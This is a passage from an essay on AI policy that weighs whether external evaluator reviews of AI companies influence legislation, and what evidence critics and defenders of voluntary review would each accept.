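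These examples show that evidence from evaluators reaches people who make rules, but not that it changed the rules. The evidence can help only if evaluators are free to share it. A company that redacts the most informative findings and then cites the review as proof of its openness gains legitimacy while keeping the evidence from legislators. This is a good reason to insist on strong publication rights even when a review has no binding authority.

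Critics and defenders would look for different kinds of proof. Van Geuns wants to know whether participation redistributed power, shifted authority over decisions and led to material changes, and wouldn't count a longer list of people consulted. Van Geuns would give public oversight boards a legal veto and let audits force the withdrawal of harmful systems. Such a critic should be impressed if outsiders made a company give up a profitable product and the company couldn't avoid this by ending their contract. Even then, some would say the decision belonged to elected representatives from the start.

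Defenders can set a lower bar, because they claim only that review improves on what companies would do alone. They could point to costly changes that a company had refused to make before a review but made afterward, or to a law that relied on reviewers' findings. They should change their minds if companies kept accepting cheap recommendations and rejecting expensive ones while telling legislators that outside review made binding rules unnecessary. Researchers could check this by recording what each recommendation would cost the company and how the company responded, then comparing those responses with what its lobbyists said about new laws.

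Illinois legislators passed the law after years of voluntary testing, so voluntary review didn't prevent legislation. But critics can reply that the law mostly holds companies to their own promises. The companies' response to a bill letting outsiders reject those promises as too weak would be much better evidence.
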